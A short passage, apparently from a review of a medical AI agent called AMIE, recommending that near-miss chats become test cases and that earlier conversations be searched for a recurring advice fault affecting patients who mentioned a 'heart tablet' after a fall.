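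Near misses are also worth turning into tests. AMIE's confusion about the operation could be tested with a set of cases that include dates shortly before and after the day of the chat. The anxious patient's chat could inform a rubric for how an agent should mention cancer when it is possible but unlikely. The chats with the two patients who had a hidden reason for their visit could become cases in which the real concern emerges only after several messages.

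The team should also search earlier conversations for the same fault. Other patients may have mentioned a "heart tablet" after a fall and received the same advice. If those conversations are recent, someone should call the patients.
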